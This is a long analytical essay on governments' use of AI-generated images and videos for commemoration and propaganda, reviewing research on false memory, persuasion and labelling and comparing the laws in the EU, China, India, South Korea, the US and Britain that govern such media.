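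*Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that video has special power over memory. The researchers told 436 people about real and invented film remakes, including an invented remake of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith, and showed clips of some. On average, 49 percent of people falsely remembered an invented remake, although the researchers counted even having heard of it as a memory. Deepfake clips produced no more false memories than written descriptions of a sentence or two. The paper cites an earlier experiment with fabricated news that had a similar result. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes another experiment, on invented stories about Irish politicians, in which deepfakes may not have been more effective than plain text either.

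AI may therefore matter more because it makes false pictures cheap than because it makes each one unusually powerful.

### From the laboratory to national history

No published experiment appears to have tested an official commemorative AI video. Research on deepfakes in general is also thin. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, included only 22 papers. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of how AI applications depict wartime atrocities in Ukraine, describes the technology's long-term effects on remembrance as unclear.

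*Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026), the closest available study of how audiences respond, compares comments on TikTok videos that use AI to put viewers inside the Black Death and the Holocaust. Comments can show what some viewers chose to write in public, but not what the rest believed or what anyone remembered later.

The memory experiments differ from national commemoration because their participants had seen the original pictures or could have followed the events in the news. People watching a video of an AI-generated soldier from the 1940s have no personal memory of him to overwrite, but the video may supply the picture that comes to mind when they think about the war.

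According to the source-monitoring framework, a theory in psychology, people judge where a mental image came from partly by how vivid and familiar it feels. Someone who saw AI-generated scenes of the Long March on television might later picture them clearly and assume they came from archive film. This is a reasonable extension of the laboratory results, but nobody has tested it on national history.

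The experiments apply more closely to the families of the dead. Moon Gwang-uk's father was there for his son's last leave, which the Marine Corps altered in its video, and he presumably knew the original photograph. He then saw an AI video with a changed expression, much like the group that made the most errors in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study. His memory of his son is surely much stronger than a stranger's memory of a picture seen for about five seconds. Still, the risk to a family's memories seems worth raising before a ministry offers them a video.

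Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested people minutes after they saw the altered pictures, but schools and ceremonies repeat a national story for years. Repetition could strengthen the effect, though grandparents, teachers and books may contradict the video and weaken it. Frenda and colleagues' result about existing attitudes suggests that patriotic viewers would show little resistance to a flattering scene, because they may already believe its message.

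### More propaganda, about as persuasive

Cheap production could increase a government's influence even if each item is no more persuasive than before. The best evidence from a real campaign comes from a study of DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023.

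Until 20 September the site mostly copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite them with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because some published articles contained notes from the model, including one about favouring Republicans and Trump. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level during the busier part of the pre-AI period. The articles also covered a wider mix of topics, although other changes at the site could explain some of this.

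Wack and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 880 Americans, using ten of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine from before it adopted AI and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The older articles came from established partisan and state outlets, so the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the work of experienced propagandists. The experiment could not show whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles persuaded more people, because that depends on how many people read them.

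Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated messages in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. Campaigns often post one message word for word from many accounts, which readers may recognise as coordinated. The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase such messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming an election was stolen and one about the COVID-19 pandemic. They then showed each of 1,200 people either the copied posts, the paraphrased posts or unrelated ones.

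Neither the paraphrased nor the copied posts had a significant overall effect on belief in the false claims. Compared with the control group, people who read the paraphrased posts gave higher estimates of how many people accepted the broader story, by 1.7 points on the study's scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). The copied posts raised this estimate by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of post was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that paraphrasing works better than copying.

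Apparent agreement still matters for legitimacy, because a citizen who privately doubts a leader may keep quiet if everyone else seems to admire him. The influencer in India who described using ChatGPT to vary captions on political posts was trying to create that impression. Dash and colleagues also found that AI-text detectors failed to recognise the paraphrases, which would make such a campaign harder to expose.

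### When AI argues back

The largest recent studies of AI persuasion involve conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), arguments packed with information persuaded people most, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used two survey experiments to compare seven models with campaign advertisements, and describes AI as a powerful alternative to such advertisements.

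AI can now also persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. On British policy issues, AI shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words a reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

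Most memorial videos lack this advantage because they contain little information and can't answer objections. The likeness of a dead soldier in Huaibei comes closer because it can answer pupils' questions. It also has the moral authority of a man who died for his country. None of these persuasion studies tested a chatbot speaking as a national hero, so the likeness could have a larger or smaller effect than those they measured.

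Experiments in which people agree to discuss politics probably exaggerate AI's effect in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

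Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and conversation prompts to increase exposure, 40 percent of the people assigned to the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the hidden arguments could not have reached them. This low exposure may be a poor guide to official propaganda, because a government can put a subject on the school timetable or a film on every state channel, while a company running a chatbot can't easily make its users talk about politics. On the other hand, basic income was a little-discussed policy chosen partly because opinions on it seemed easy to move, and views about the nation and its war dead may be much firmer.

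### Do labels reduce the effect?

Labels did not solve the problem in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study. Every second-round picture carried an "AI-enhanced" label, and people who saw edited versions still made more errors. The labels may have helped a little, but the study can't show this because nobody saw the pictures without them.

Nash's *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* reports three experiments with nearly 600 British adults. Some people saw a genuine photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay or the 2011 royal wedding, and others saw a version with added protesters and police. A third group saw a doctored version with a note admitting the alteration or with deliberately clumsy editing, such as a police motorcycle without a front wheel. Both believable and obvious fakes raised people's estimates of how many spectators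 had been protesters, with medium-sized effects. Nash found no reliable evidence that the note or the clumsy editing reduced this effect.

Most other beliefs did not change, including how positively people viewed the events. Nash suggests that merely seeing protesters made unrest feel familiar or reminded people of other protests. If so, telling viewers that a scene is artificial doesn't address the cause, because the picture stays in their minds.

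Labeling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written the messages did not significantly change this effect, though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

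A fake can also change how people feel about someone even when they don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a deepfake of a politician making an extreme statement that was out of character. Most viewers doubted the video, yet their opinion of the politician fell. A fact-check further lowered belief in the video but did not reverse the drop in opinion, which had largely faded by the end of the week. The White House's altered image of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears could have hurt her reputation in the same way, even among people who later learned of the alteration. The experiment did not test whether a flattering fake improves a leader's reputation among people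 who know it is fake.

AI images can also reduce support for a cause. In three experiments, *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* compared messages about climate action with and without AI pictures of fires, floods and storms. Realistic pictures reduced support among viewers who suspected AI had made them. People who already disliked the message may have been more likely to suspect AI, so suspicion may not have caused all of the drop. Still, a ministry can't avoid this risk by leaving its AI images unlabeled, because viewers can become suspicious without a label.

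The larger experiments on image labels address a different problem. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, which involved 7,579 Americans in two experiments, used posts that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. But a video of a dead marine at his brother's wedding misleads few people about what happened. A useful test of a label on that video would measure whether the video still changed viewers' opinions of the marine, the armed forces or the government.

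### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

All these experiments rest on the assumption that propaganda succeeds by changing what people think about its subject. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that propaganda can instead work by displaying a government's strength, which would explain why authoritarian governments keep producing messages that citizens ignore or laugh at. Citizens who don't believe the message may still conclude that a state able to put it on every screen and in every classroom can also deal with dissent.

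A simplified version of the argument uses three quantities. Let *B* be what a government gains by looking strong, *s* the cost of a large propaganda display to a strong government and *w* the cost to a weak one. The strong government has more money, more control over the media and more obedient officials, so *s* is lower than *w*. The display is informative when

*s* < *B* < *w*.

If only a strong government would find a propaganda display worth its cost, citizens who see one can infer that their government is strong, whatever they think of the message.

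Huang tested the idea by surveying Chinese college students. Students with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the government could keep order and less willing to take part in dissent. Exposure was not random, and students in China have reason to be careful when answering questions about dissent. But the results are hard to explain if the courses worked by winning students over.

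Generative AI complicates this account because it makes the display cheaper. If *w* falls below *B*, a weak government can afford the same show as a strong one, and citizens can no longer infer strength from it. An AI video of a heroic soldier is a poor signal by itself because a student could make one at home. Getting it onto every channel, into every school and past every critic is costly, and AI has not made that much cheaper, so a state can still show its strength through distribution.

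The edited portraits of Mojtaba Khamenei may have sent the opposite signal, since a government that could safely photograph its leader would presumably have done so. The altered arrest photograph in the United States fits the theory better. Even people who knew that Levy Armstrong had not cried could see that the White House was willing to humiliate someone it had arrested and would not apologise. She interpreted the picture similarly, as a threat.

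Huang developed the theory for authoritarian states, and it probably applies less well where people can safely mock the government. The theory also doesn't rule out sincere persuasion, since some viewers may love the AI soldier while others notice only that nobody dares to laugh at him. In an experiment, researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking viewers whether they admired the government more and whether they thought resistance was less likely to succeed.

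### Backlash and the liar's dividend

Propaganda meant to display strength can make a government less popular. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang reported that crude propaganda worsened Chinese citizens' opinion of their government but also made them less willing to protest. An authoritarian ruler might accept this trade-off for a while, but resentment could become dangerous once the government no longer looked strong. An elected leader has more reason to worry, because irritated voters can vote against the leader without having to protest.

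AI videos can also reduce trust in real ones. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reports this effect in a study of 100 people, some of whom watched realistic AI videos before everyone watched videos made by people. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a government that mixes generated scenes with archive film could lead viewers to doubt genuine evidence of what its soldiers did or suffered.

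The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain when people doubt whether recordings are real. As fakes become more common, a false claim that a real recording is fake becomes easier to believe.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a true story misinformation. More than 15,000 Americans took part, learning of a real politician's scandal and then seeing the politician deny it. When the scandal appeared as text, the denial raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation and worked better than silence or an apology. It was less effective against video, but that may change as more people learn how easy it is to make realistic AI video.

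Accusations by other people can also make viewers doubt real footage. Marquart and a co-author showed people an authentic video and an accusation that it was misinformation or disinformation. The second round had 788 participants. The accusation made the video less credible to them for at least three days, but it didn't change their policy preferences. They found the accusation of disinformation, which is more extreme, less credible than the accusation of misinformation.

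Leaders who use AI openly can find their own genuine recordings doubted. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, people dismissed a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu as fake, and he posted another to prove he was alive. His office had already released a video in which AI made him appear to speak Farsi. That video had shown viewers that an official recording of him could be partly synthetic, though blaming it for the rumour would go too far.

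The liar's dividend can also help governments. It hurts a state that needs people to believe a real recording, such as a police appeal or evidence of an enemy's crimes, but it helps when the state wants people to doubt real evidence, as supporters of Iran's government did with the photograph from the Kahrizak morgue. A government with more to hide than to prove could benefit overall, even if the public also stopped trusting the government's own videos.

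## What rules bind a government that makes synthetic media?

Most recent laws on synthetic media rely on labels, although experiments give little reason to think that labels change what viewers believe. Lawmakers have usually placed the duty to label on companies that supply AI software or on platforms that carry its output. A ministry that uses a commercial video generator is a customer, so a labelling law applies to it only if lawmakers also gave duties to customers and did not exempt the state. Older rules on government publicity, the dead and war cover some of the cases that labelling laws miss.

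### Europe's duty to label

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule for governments. Article 50 sets separate duties for "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them. A public authority can be either. Since 2 August 2026, deployers who make a deepfake have had to disclose that AI generated or altered it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not delay this duty. It gave extra time only to providers, who had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market.

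The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The Act defines a deepfake more broadly than most people would, covering realistic AI images, sound or video of people, objects, places or events that would falsely appear authentic or truthful, whatever the maker intended. The Commission includes things that could plausibly have existed, so an invented soldier in a realistic 1940s trench could count. It also mentions replicas of dead actors and scenes that evoke historical events.

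Under these guidelines, neither a cartoon of a historical event nor an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is a deepfake. A talking oil painting of John Adams is harder to classify. The Commission treats "truthful" as a separate test from "authentic", and while nobody would mistake the painting for a recording, a viewer could believe that Adams said the line about facts and feelings.

Small edits such as colour correction and noise reduction usually need no label. The Commission also tolerates purely aesthetic changes to a background, but not substantial changes to the background of a news photograph. Mojtaba Khamenei's portrait, with the rally behind him removed, falls somewhere between the two. The White House's altered arrest photograph would be an easier case, because the false tears changed what the picture showed about the woman.

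Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose their use of AI, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A ministry might well want its memorial film to qualify as art, but the Commission interprets this category strictly and requires the full label when a work is both creative and informative. It says that realistic AI scenes of the Holocaust on social media, for example, do not qualify.

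People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so an invisible watermark is not enough. A notice at the start of a video is not enough either if viewers are likely to join partway through. A government has to consider children and elderly people if it can foresee that they will watch, but it need not plan for anyone who might later forward the file.

### What the European rule leaves out

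Article 50 does not cover a government that only reposts someone else's video, because the Commission does not count people or organisations that merely distribute a deepfake as deployers. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, including those who post deepfakes on social media. If a volunteer at home makes a deepfake of a dead soldier and a ministry shares it, neither has to label it under Article 50. The Commission only encourages distributors to help viewers recognise AI content.

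The exemption leaves a large gap, because governments often get patriotic videos from volunteers. People's Daily promoted the AI soldier made by the creator "No. 8", and an EU government could do the same without a label. The exemption would not apply if the government had directed the volunteer's work or the volunteer regularly earned money from such videos, but a regulator would first have to find that out.

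Commissioned work is less of a problem. If a government body hires an agency and leaves it to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency, not the government body, would ordinarily be the deployer and would have to label the video. A ministry that orders an AI likeness of a named soldier has made that decision itself, so it would probably share the duty to label it.

Defence ministries may also be exempt from the EU AI Act, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this by citing international law on lethal force and each country's responsibility for its own security, but these reasons have little to do with a film made to comfort a soldier's mother.

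Under the recital, whether the Act applies depends on what a system is used for. The Act covers a military AI system used for a civilian or humanitarian purpose, even temporarily, but does not cover a civilian system when it is used for defence. A fake radio message meant to mislead an enemy would therefore be exempt, while a film for schools about a dead soldier probably would not. A recruitment video could reasonably be treated as either exempt or covered. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, it will probably be hard to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers.

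In theory, the Act could also apply to foreign governments. The Commission interprets it as covering deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see their output, for instance because they post it on the open internet. A realistic deepfake on the White House's X account would then need a label. But governments generally have immunity from other countries' regulators for their official acts, so it is hard to imagine an EU authority enforcing that requirement.

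### A duty without a fine

A company that breaks Article 50 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Chapter XII of the Act lets each member state decide how far its own public bodies can be fined. Germany's implementing law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, in July 2026, rules out fines against public authorities for breaches of the Act.

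German regulators must also notify the body that supervises the offending authority, and normally have to let it comment before they act. They can skip this step in urgent cases. If a unit of the German armed forces had made the video, the supervisor would be the defence ministry.

There is a reasonable case for exempting public bodies from fines, since a fine on a ministry mostly moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another, and the officials who made the video lose nothing. But lawmakers could have required the ministry to publish a correction instead. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €750,000, so the Commission could be fined for an unlabelled deepfake that would bring no fine for a German ministry.

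Anyone can complain to a regulator about a suspected breach. No regulator appears to have applied Article 50 to a government yet, but the duty is only four months old and does not cover deepfakes made before August 2026.

### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* describes two kinds of label, a visible or audible one for users and a hidden one. According to the law firm DS Avocats, the measures apply to online service providers that three earlier regulations cover. People and organisations that post AI content must also declare it and use the platform's labelling tool.

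The measures do not exempt state media, so a state broadcaster that posts AI scenes of the Long March online should label them. They do make an exception for users who need unlabelled files. Tom's Hardware's *China will enforce clear flagging of all AI generated content* quotes the regulator as citing "social concerns and industrial needs", a phrase that could cover much official work. Users who receive unlabelled files must still declare them when posting them.

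Enforcement is the weaker part because no independent body can overrule the Chinese Communist Party's decisions about how to show its history. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also the office of a party commission, and the party controls the leading state media. Officials can still discipline a city newspaper that omits a label.

India amended its rules for internet platforms in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and attach data showing where it came from. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check their answers and label it. These duties fall on the companies, so a ministry that posts a video must tell the platform whether it is synthetic but has no separate duty as a government. The amendment also gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after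 a government or court order. It gives citizens no comparable way to have the state's videos removed.

In October 2025, before elections in the state of Bihar, India's Election Commission issued an advisory that told parties and candidates to put a label on AI content covering at least a tenth of the visible area. They must also name whoever was responsible for the content. These rules would have exposed the hidden AI in the dubbed speeches and personal greetings of 2024. The advisory covers campaigns but not ministries. Under a separate code of conduct, governing parties must not use public money or official media for partisan publicity during elections, but the code is not a statute.

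South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If AI-generated sound, pictures or video are hard to distinguish from reality, the Act requires AI businesses to tell users that they come from AI. State bodies can count as AI businesses if they supply an AI product or service. But the science ministry, which enforces the Act, treats people who merely use AI tools to make content as users, who have no duty to label it.

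The Act also excludes AI used only for national defence or security. This exclusion may make little difference to memorial videos, because a regiment that buys a video generator counts as an ordinary user and already has no duty to label what it makes. A museum that lets visitors talk to a dead soldier's likeness would find the duty harder to avoid, because it would be offering an interactive service. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

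South Korean election law is much stricter. Since January 2024, nobody may use realistic AI deepfakes to campaign during the 90 days before an election, and offenders can go to prison. A video like the one of an "AI Yoon Seok-yeol" endorsing a local candidate would now be illegal in that period, whoever made it.

### The American ban on propaganda

The United States has restricted official propaganda since the early 1950s. In its annual spending laws, Congress forbids agencies to use public money for domestic "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. Congress has never defined those words, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interprets the ban as covering three things: publicity that inflates an agency's importance, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda, which hides the government's role from its audience.

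In 2004 the GAO found that the Medicare agency had broken the rule by sending television stations ready-made news reports in which a hired narrator posed as a reporter. Viewers could not tell that the government had made the reports. In 2015 the GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had done something similar on social media, where hundreds of people posted a message the agency had written in support of its own policy. Their followers could not see who had written it.

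Neither case involved AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an agency that secretly paid a creator for patriotic AI videos. The American rule covers this practice, which Article 50 can miss. The GAO reports its findings to Congress but cannot punish anyone. The Justice Department has also disputed the GAO's interpretation, arguing in 2005 that the ban did not cover purely factual reports whose source was hidden.

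The ban restricts propaganda much less when a government signs it. The White House posted the false picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong under its own name, so the post was not covert. The picture also concerned a federal arrest, which gives it some connection to official business, and the GAO finds material purely partisan only when it has no such connection. The Labor Department's "Golden Age" poster has a similar defence because it advertised apprenticeships. In both cases, whether the ban applies depends on who spoke and why, not on whether the picture was true.

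Levy Armstrong could not easily have sued for damages either. The statute that lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs by its employees excludes claims for libel and slander. A private citizen who posted the same picture would have had less protection from such a suit.

### A bill that names the president

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act, would address the alteration itself. Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Pete Sessions introduced the bill in December 2025. It would bar federal officials, expressly including the president and vice president, from publishing AI content without a prominent, plain-language disclaimer. The disclaimer would have to explain how the official had generated or altered the content and with what technology. The White House would have had to state under the arrest photograph that AI had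 added the tears.

The bill has no exception for jokes or art. Officials could omit the disclaimer for minor edits, internal messages and some classified material. According to Bill Foster's office, text would need a label only if no human had reviewed it before publication (*Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content*, 2025).

Another exception would let an official post unlabelled AI content on a personal account if it had nothing to do with official duties. The picture of Donald Trump as pope would probably qualify on his Truth Social account, but not on the White House's. An AI image promoting his immigration policy would need a disclaimer on either account.

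Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, if an agency's employee broke the rule, the agency's head would have to withdraw the content as far as possible, admit the breach, explain how it happened and, where appropriate, send a corrected version to the same audience. The president and vice-president would have the same duties for content they published themselves. This remedy seems to suit a false picture better than a fine would, because it reaches the people who saw the picture. The president would also have to send Congress and the budget director, whom he appoints, a plan for correcting his conduct. Ordinary officials could face disciplinary action, but the president could be disciplined only through impeachment.

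The House referred the bill to its oversight committee, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Brian Schatz, takes the more common approach of placing duties on AI providers. The providers' labels would help viewers, but an official could crop out a visible label unless the law also forbade that.

### Britain's rule for its own communicators

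Britain has no general law on labelling AI content, but the Government Communication Service, the professional body for official communicators, has a policy on generative AI. The policy forbids communicators to create misleading content or to use AI to alter existing material in a way that removes or replaces its original meaning.

This second rule is narrower than Article 50 but stricter in one respect, because it forbids false alterations that Article 50 would allow with a label. It would have prohibited adding tears to a real arrest photograph. It might also prohibit editing a dead marine's indifferent expression to look like peaceful sleep, depending on what officials thought the photograph meant.

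The policy's weakness is that the government polices itself. It applies to civil servants' communications work, not to political parties or to ministers posting as politicians. A future government could change it without asking Parliament, and no regulator is dedicated to enforcing it if a member of the public objects to an image.

### Who can object on behalf of the dead?

Data protection law does little to protect the dead. The European Commission notes that the law covers a deepfake only if it contains information about an identifiable living person. South Korea's law has the same basic limit. But memorial videos often also show living relatives, who keep their own rights. The clip of Moon Gwang-uk also showed his father, so the Marine Corps still had to follow data protection law when using the father's image.

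Some countries protect a dead person's likeness. In Germany, for ten years after a person's death, anyone who publishes their portrait generally needs the close relatives' consent. Portraits of people of historical interest are exempt unless publication would harm the relatives' legitimate interests. German courts also protect the dead against serious distortion of their character, and that protection can last longer than ten years.

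American law on digital replicas of the dead varies by state and mostly concerns money. California, for example, lets the heirs of well-known people control certain replicas for 70 years after death, with exceptions for uses such as news and documentaries. Such laws protect performers' estates from film studios and advertisers, and would seldom help the parents of a soldier whose likeness a public body had animated for a ceremony.

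In China, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name or likeness, but they don't always agree. OECD's *AI-Generated Video of Deceased Tea Expert Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* collects reports about a tea company that used AI to show Zhang Tianfu, an expert who had died eight years earlier, endorsing its products. A son had authorised the video, but Zhang's widow objected and the family threatened to sue. Officials called the company in for questioning. A ministry with one relative's consent could face the same problem, although relatives would probably find a state memorial much harder to challenge than a tea advertisement.

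### Heroes whom only the state may alter

China gives extra protection to people it officially recognises as heroes and martyrs. A 2018 law forbids anyone to distort, defame or deny their deeds. If no relative sues, public prosecutors can. Since March 2021, insulting heroes and martyrs has also been a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

Chinese courts have used criminal law against people who posted a few sentences. In 2022 a court sentenced Luo Changping, a former investigative journalist, to seven months in prison for mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death during the Korean War, after he watched a popular film about them. In January 2026, China's broadcasting regulator ran a month-long campaign against AI videos that irreverently altered classic stories, including works about revolutionary history and heroes.

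The same 2018 law tells public bodies to publicise heroes' deeds and encourages artists to depict them. It therefore supports projects like the talking likeness of Chen Shihe that the veterans bureau in Huaibei had students build. The students gave Chen opinions for which the military's newspaper cited no document. A citizen who made a likeness of Chen say he had been terrified and regretted enlisting would also be inventing his opinions, but would risk prosecution.

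The law does not openly permit the state to distort a hero, but police, prosecutors and courts under party leadership decide what counts as distortion, and they are unlikely to treat a flattering invention as an insult. An unflattering invention may be a crime even if it is closer to how frightened soldiers usually talk.

Supporters of these laws can point to a real harm. In South Korea, Yu Gwan-sun's grandniece described the pain that mocking videos caused her. She had little remedy because Korean law punishes defamation of a dead person only when someone publicly alleges false facts, which leaves out much ridicule. A narrow law against degrading fakes could help such families. China's law goes much further by also protecting the official account of the past from people who dispute it.

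Russia's criminal code punishes insults to the memory of "defenders of the Fatherland", with up to five years in prison for offences committed online. In Turkey, a 1951 law makes it a crime to insult the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder. In either country, a state film could invent lines in which such a figure praises the present government, with much less risk than a satirist would face.

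American courts have limited at least one law of this kind. After a man in Arizona sold anti-war T-shirts printed with the names of soldiers killed in Iraq, the state made it a crime to use dead soldiers' names commercially without their families' consent. A federal judge held that the state could not apply the law to his shirts because they were political speech. The shirts deeply upset some families, but the ruling kept the government from being the only one able to use the war dead to make a political point.

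### International standards on official lies

In March 2017, four international experts on freedom of expression issued a joint declaration on "fake news", disinformation and propaganda. They held posts at the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. They declared that state actors should not make, sponsor, encourage or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false, or that show reckless disregard for verifiable information.

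Unlike Article 50, the declaration covers a ministry that reposts a false video, and failing to check the video is no excuse. Iranian embassies would have breached it by sharing the fake missile attack on Tel Aviv, as would the White House with the arrest photograph. But the declaration is not a treaty, and no court enforces it. It also concerns false statements, so it barely applies to a dead marine at a wedding or to what a history exhibit leaves out.

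The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, requires its parties to prohibit "propaganda for war" by law. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this as covering propaganda that threatens or leads to aggression, but not advocacy of self-defence. Ethiopia is a party, and AI videos that celebrate an Ethiopian conquest of the port of Assab seem close to the kind of propaganda the treaty covers. Its government could answer that it wants a peaceful solution and did not make the videos.

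### Deceiving an enemy in war

The law of war permits armies to deceive each other. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows "ruses of war" such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy. Perfidy means deliberately convincing enemies that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, and then betraying their trust.

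An AI-generated radio order that sends enemy troops down the wrong road is a ruse. An AI video of soldiers surrendering, made to draw the enemy close enough to shoot, is perfidy, and so is a fake Red Cross message used to lure troops into an ambush. A deepfake of a president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms, like the one of Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelensky that hackers spread in March 2022, is probably a ruse, because it gives a false order but does not abuse a promise of legal protection.

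The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the 1977 treaty, but its ban on killing or injuring by perfidy still binds them as customary law. The ban does not protect civilians from their own government's lies. It also does not cover Iran's picture of a supposedly downed Israeli jet or Israel's apparently AI-made clip of the strike on Evin prison, because neither betrayed an enemy's trust in legal protection.

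The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to protect prisoners of war from insults and public curiosity. A government that posted an AI-altered picture of a captured soldier in tears could break that rule, even if it labelled the picture as altered. The law of war gives no equivalent protection to a civilian whom police arrest at home.

### Platform rules for official accounts

Platforms can apply their rules to a foreign government whether or not it has legal immunity. YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content since 2024, and TikTok requires labels on realistic AI content. Meta labels content on Facebook and Instagram when it detects signs of AI or when users disclose that they used it. Several platforms also label state-controlled media, although X stopped doing so in 2023.

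Platforms often give official accounts more leeway than ordinary ones. They have argued that voters should be able to see what their leaders post, even when a post would otherwise break the rules. That is a good reason to keep an official falsehood available as evidence, but not to leave it unlabeled.

The largest platforms can punish a head of government. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Trump in January 2021 after his supporters attacked the Capitol. They later restored his accounts, and in 2025 their owners together paid tens of millions of dollars to settle his lawsuits. Those settlements may discourage platforms from labelling a president's AI images. Trump posts most of his AI images on Truth Social, which belongs to a company he founded.

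The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks from their services. The European Commission notes that one way to do this is to label realistic fakes prominently, whether or not AI made them. A platform could therefore label a volunteer's soldier video even if neither the volunteer nor the ministry that shared it was required to.

The table below compares the rules. "No known case" means that no application to a government's synthetic media has come to public notice.

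| Rule | Does it cover a government's own video? | Main exemption or gap | Who enforces it? | Applied to a government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Purely military uses; reposts | National regulators, which in Germany cannot fine public bodies | No known case |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, when posted online | Unlabelled files on request | Party-state regulators | No known case |
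| India's platform rules | Only through the platform | No separate duty for ministries | IT ministry | No known case |
| India's election advisories | Parties and candidates only | Ministries | Election Commission | No known case |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Only if the body supplies an AI service | Ordinary users; purely defence AI | Science ministry | No known case |
| US ban on "publicity or propaganda" | Yes | Signed posts connected to official business | GAO, which reports to Congress | Yes, but not over AI |
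| REAL Act (US bill) | Yes, including the president's | Personal posts unrelated to official duties | Agency heads, inspectors general and the GAO | Not law |
| British communications policy | Yes, if civil servants make it | Party material | The government itself | No known case |
| China's law on heroes and martyrs | Yes, on paper | Officials decide what counts as distortion | Police and prosecutors | No known case; courts have jailed citizens |
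| 2017 joint declaration | Yes, including reposts | Not binding | Nobody | Not applicable |
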